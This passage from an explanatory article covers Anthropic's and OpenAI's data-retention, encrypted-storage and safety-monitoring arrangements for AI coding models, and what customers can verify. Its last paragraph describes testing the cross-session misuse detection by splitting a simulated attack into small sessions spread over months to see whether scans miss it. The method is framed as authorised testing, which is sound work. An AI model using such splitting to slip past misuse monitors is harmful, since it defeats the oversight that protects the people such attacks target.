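The retention setting covers a whole workspace or subscription, even though only certain models require it. If a company turns on retention for a workspace so that developers can use Fable for difficult tasks, Anthropic also stores their routine work with Opus in that workspace. It is safer to create a workspace for Fable alone and give its keys only to the developers who need that model.

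Anthropic said in September that EFS would support Claude Code, but its December API documentation still lists only the two older ZDR offerings for Claude Code. A company planning to use Claude Code with EFS should ask which sign-in method is required. Under EFS, an employer may also acquire a 30-day record of its developers' prompts that it didn't have before. The rules on monitoring employees apply to that record as they do to other logs.

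Security teams can face a retention requirement even if they don't use Fable or Mythos. Through its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic relaxes some safeguards so that approved professionals can do work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Enrolment requires data retention, and the programme includes newer Opus and Sonnet models that aren't Covered Models. Organisations with a retention exemption can keep ZDR for internal work. Participants who use Google Cloud's Agent Platform also have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

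Codex users faced no equivalent of the June rule. A developer whose API key has ZDR keeps it when using OpenAI's most capable models, unless OpenAI withdraws a model from that customer under the Safety Retention rule described earlier. PSP is for eligible business and API customers. The Next Web notes that personal ChatGPT plans never had ZDR and keep their existing data settings.

OpenAI's August post doesn't mention Codex, so it isn't clear how PSP would work with it. Codex stores conversations on the developer's laptop, where a developer under suspicion could delete them. For a reliable safety record, a company would more likely need central storage that receives a copy of each request and reply.

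OpenAI planned to begin rolling out PSP and publish a technical white paper in September. Whether it did either on schedule is uncertain. Metz's November report says that OpenAI offers ZDR to eligible customers of its most advanced models, but it doesn't mention PSP.

Metz also reports that OpenAI had begun alpha tests of private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while its systems processed them. That would go further than ZDR and PSP, under which OpenAI's servers still handle readable text. OpenAI would then have to run any safety check inside the same protected system or do without it.

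Anthropic's rule applies only to Claude models, so it doesn't affect developers who use Gemini CLI with Google's own models.

### What customers can check for themselves

Customers can verify more about EFS than about ordinary retention. When Anthropic stores the text, customers have to trust its account of who read it. With EFS, the text sits in the customer's own cloud account with the customer's own audit logging, so the customer should be able to see each time the scanning software opens the files. The customer can also confirm that old records are deleted on schedule.

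The software has to read the files unencrypted to scan them, and a customer can't easily check what it does with the text afterward. The promise that only an alert reaches Anthropic therefore depends on how the cloud company isolates the software and what the software can send out. The same problem applies to PSP because, although OpenAI says its staff don't have a copy of the customer's keys, its automated systems still need some way to read the text.

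Neither company has published an independent audit that settles this. In July, Anthropic's retention policy referred readers to a technical white paper on the company's threat model and privacy controls. The October version no longer mentions the paper, perhaps because EFS had made parts of it out of date. The Next Web noted in August that the technical details of PSP weren't public.

Anthropic's announcement includes favourable statements from banks, law firms and software companies, some of which helped design EFS. These are good evidence that the design meets their legal and contractual needs, but not that it catches attackers, because they date from September 1, almost three months before the first release. Help Net Security adds that the 100 or so customers who gave feedback were a self-selected group of large buyers and don't represent the market.

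Large customers could test the detection themselves. A bank's security team, with permission from everyone concerned, could simulate an attack in 60 small sessions and record whether an alert arrived and how long it took. It could then spread the same attack over two months to see whether the scans missed it. The team would probably need approval under the Cyber Verification Program first, because Anthropic's live safeguards might otherwise block the individual requests before there was a pattern for the cross-session check to detect.
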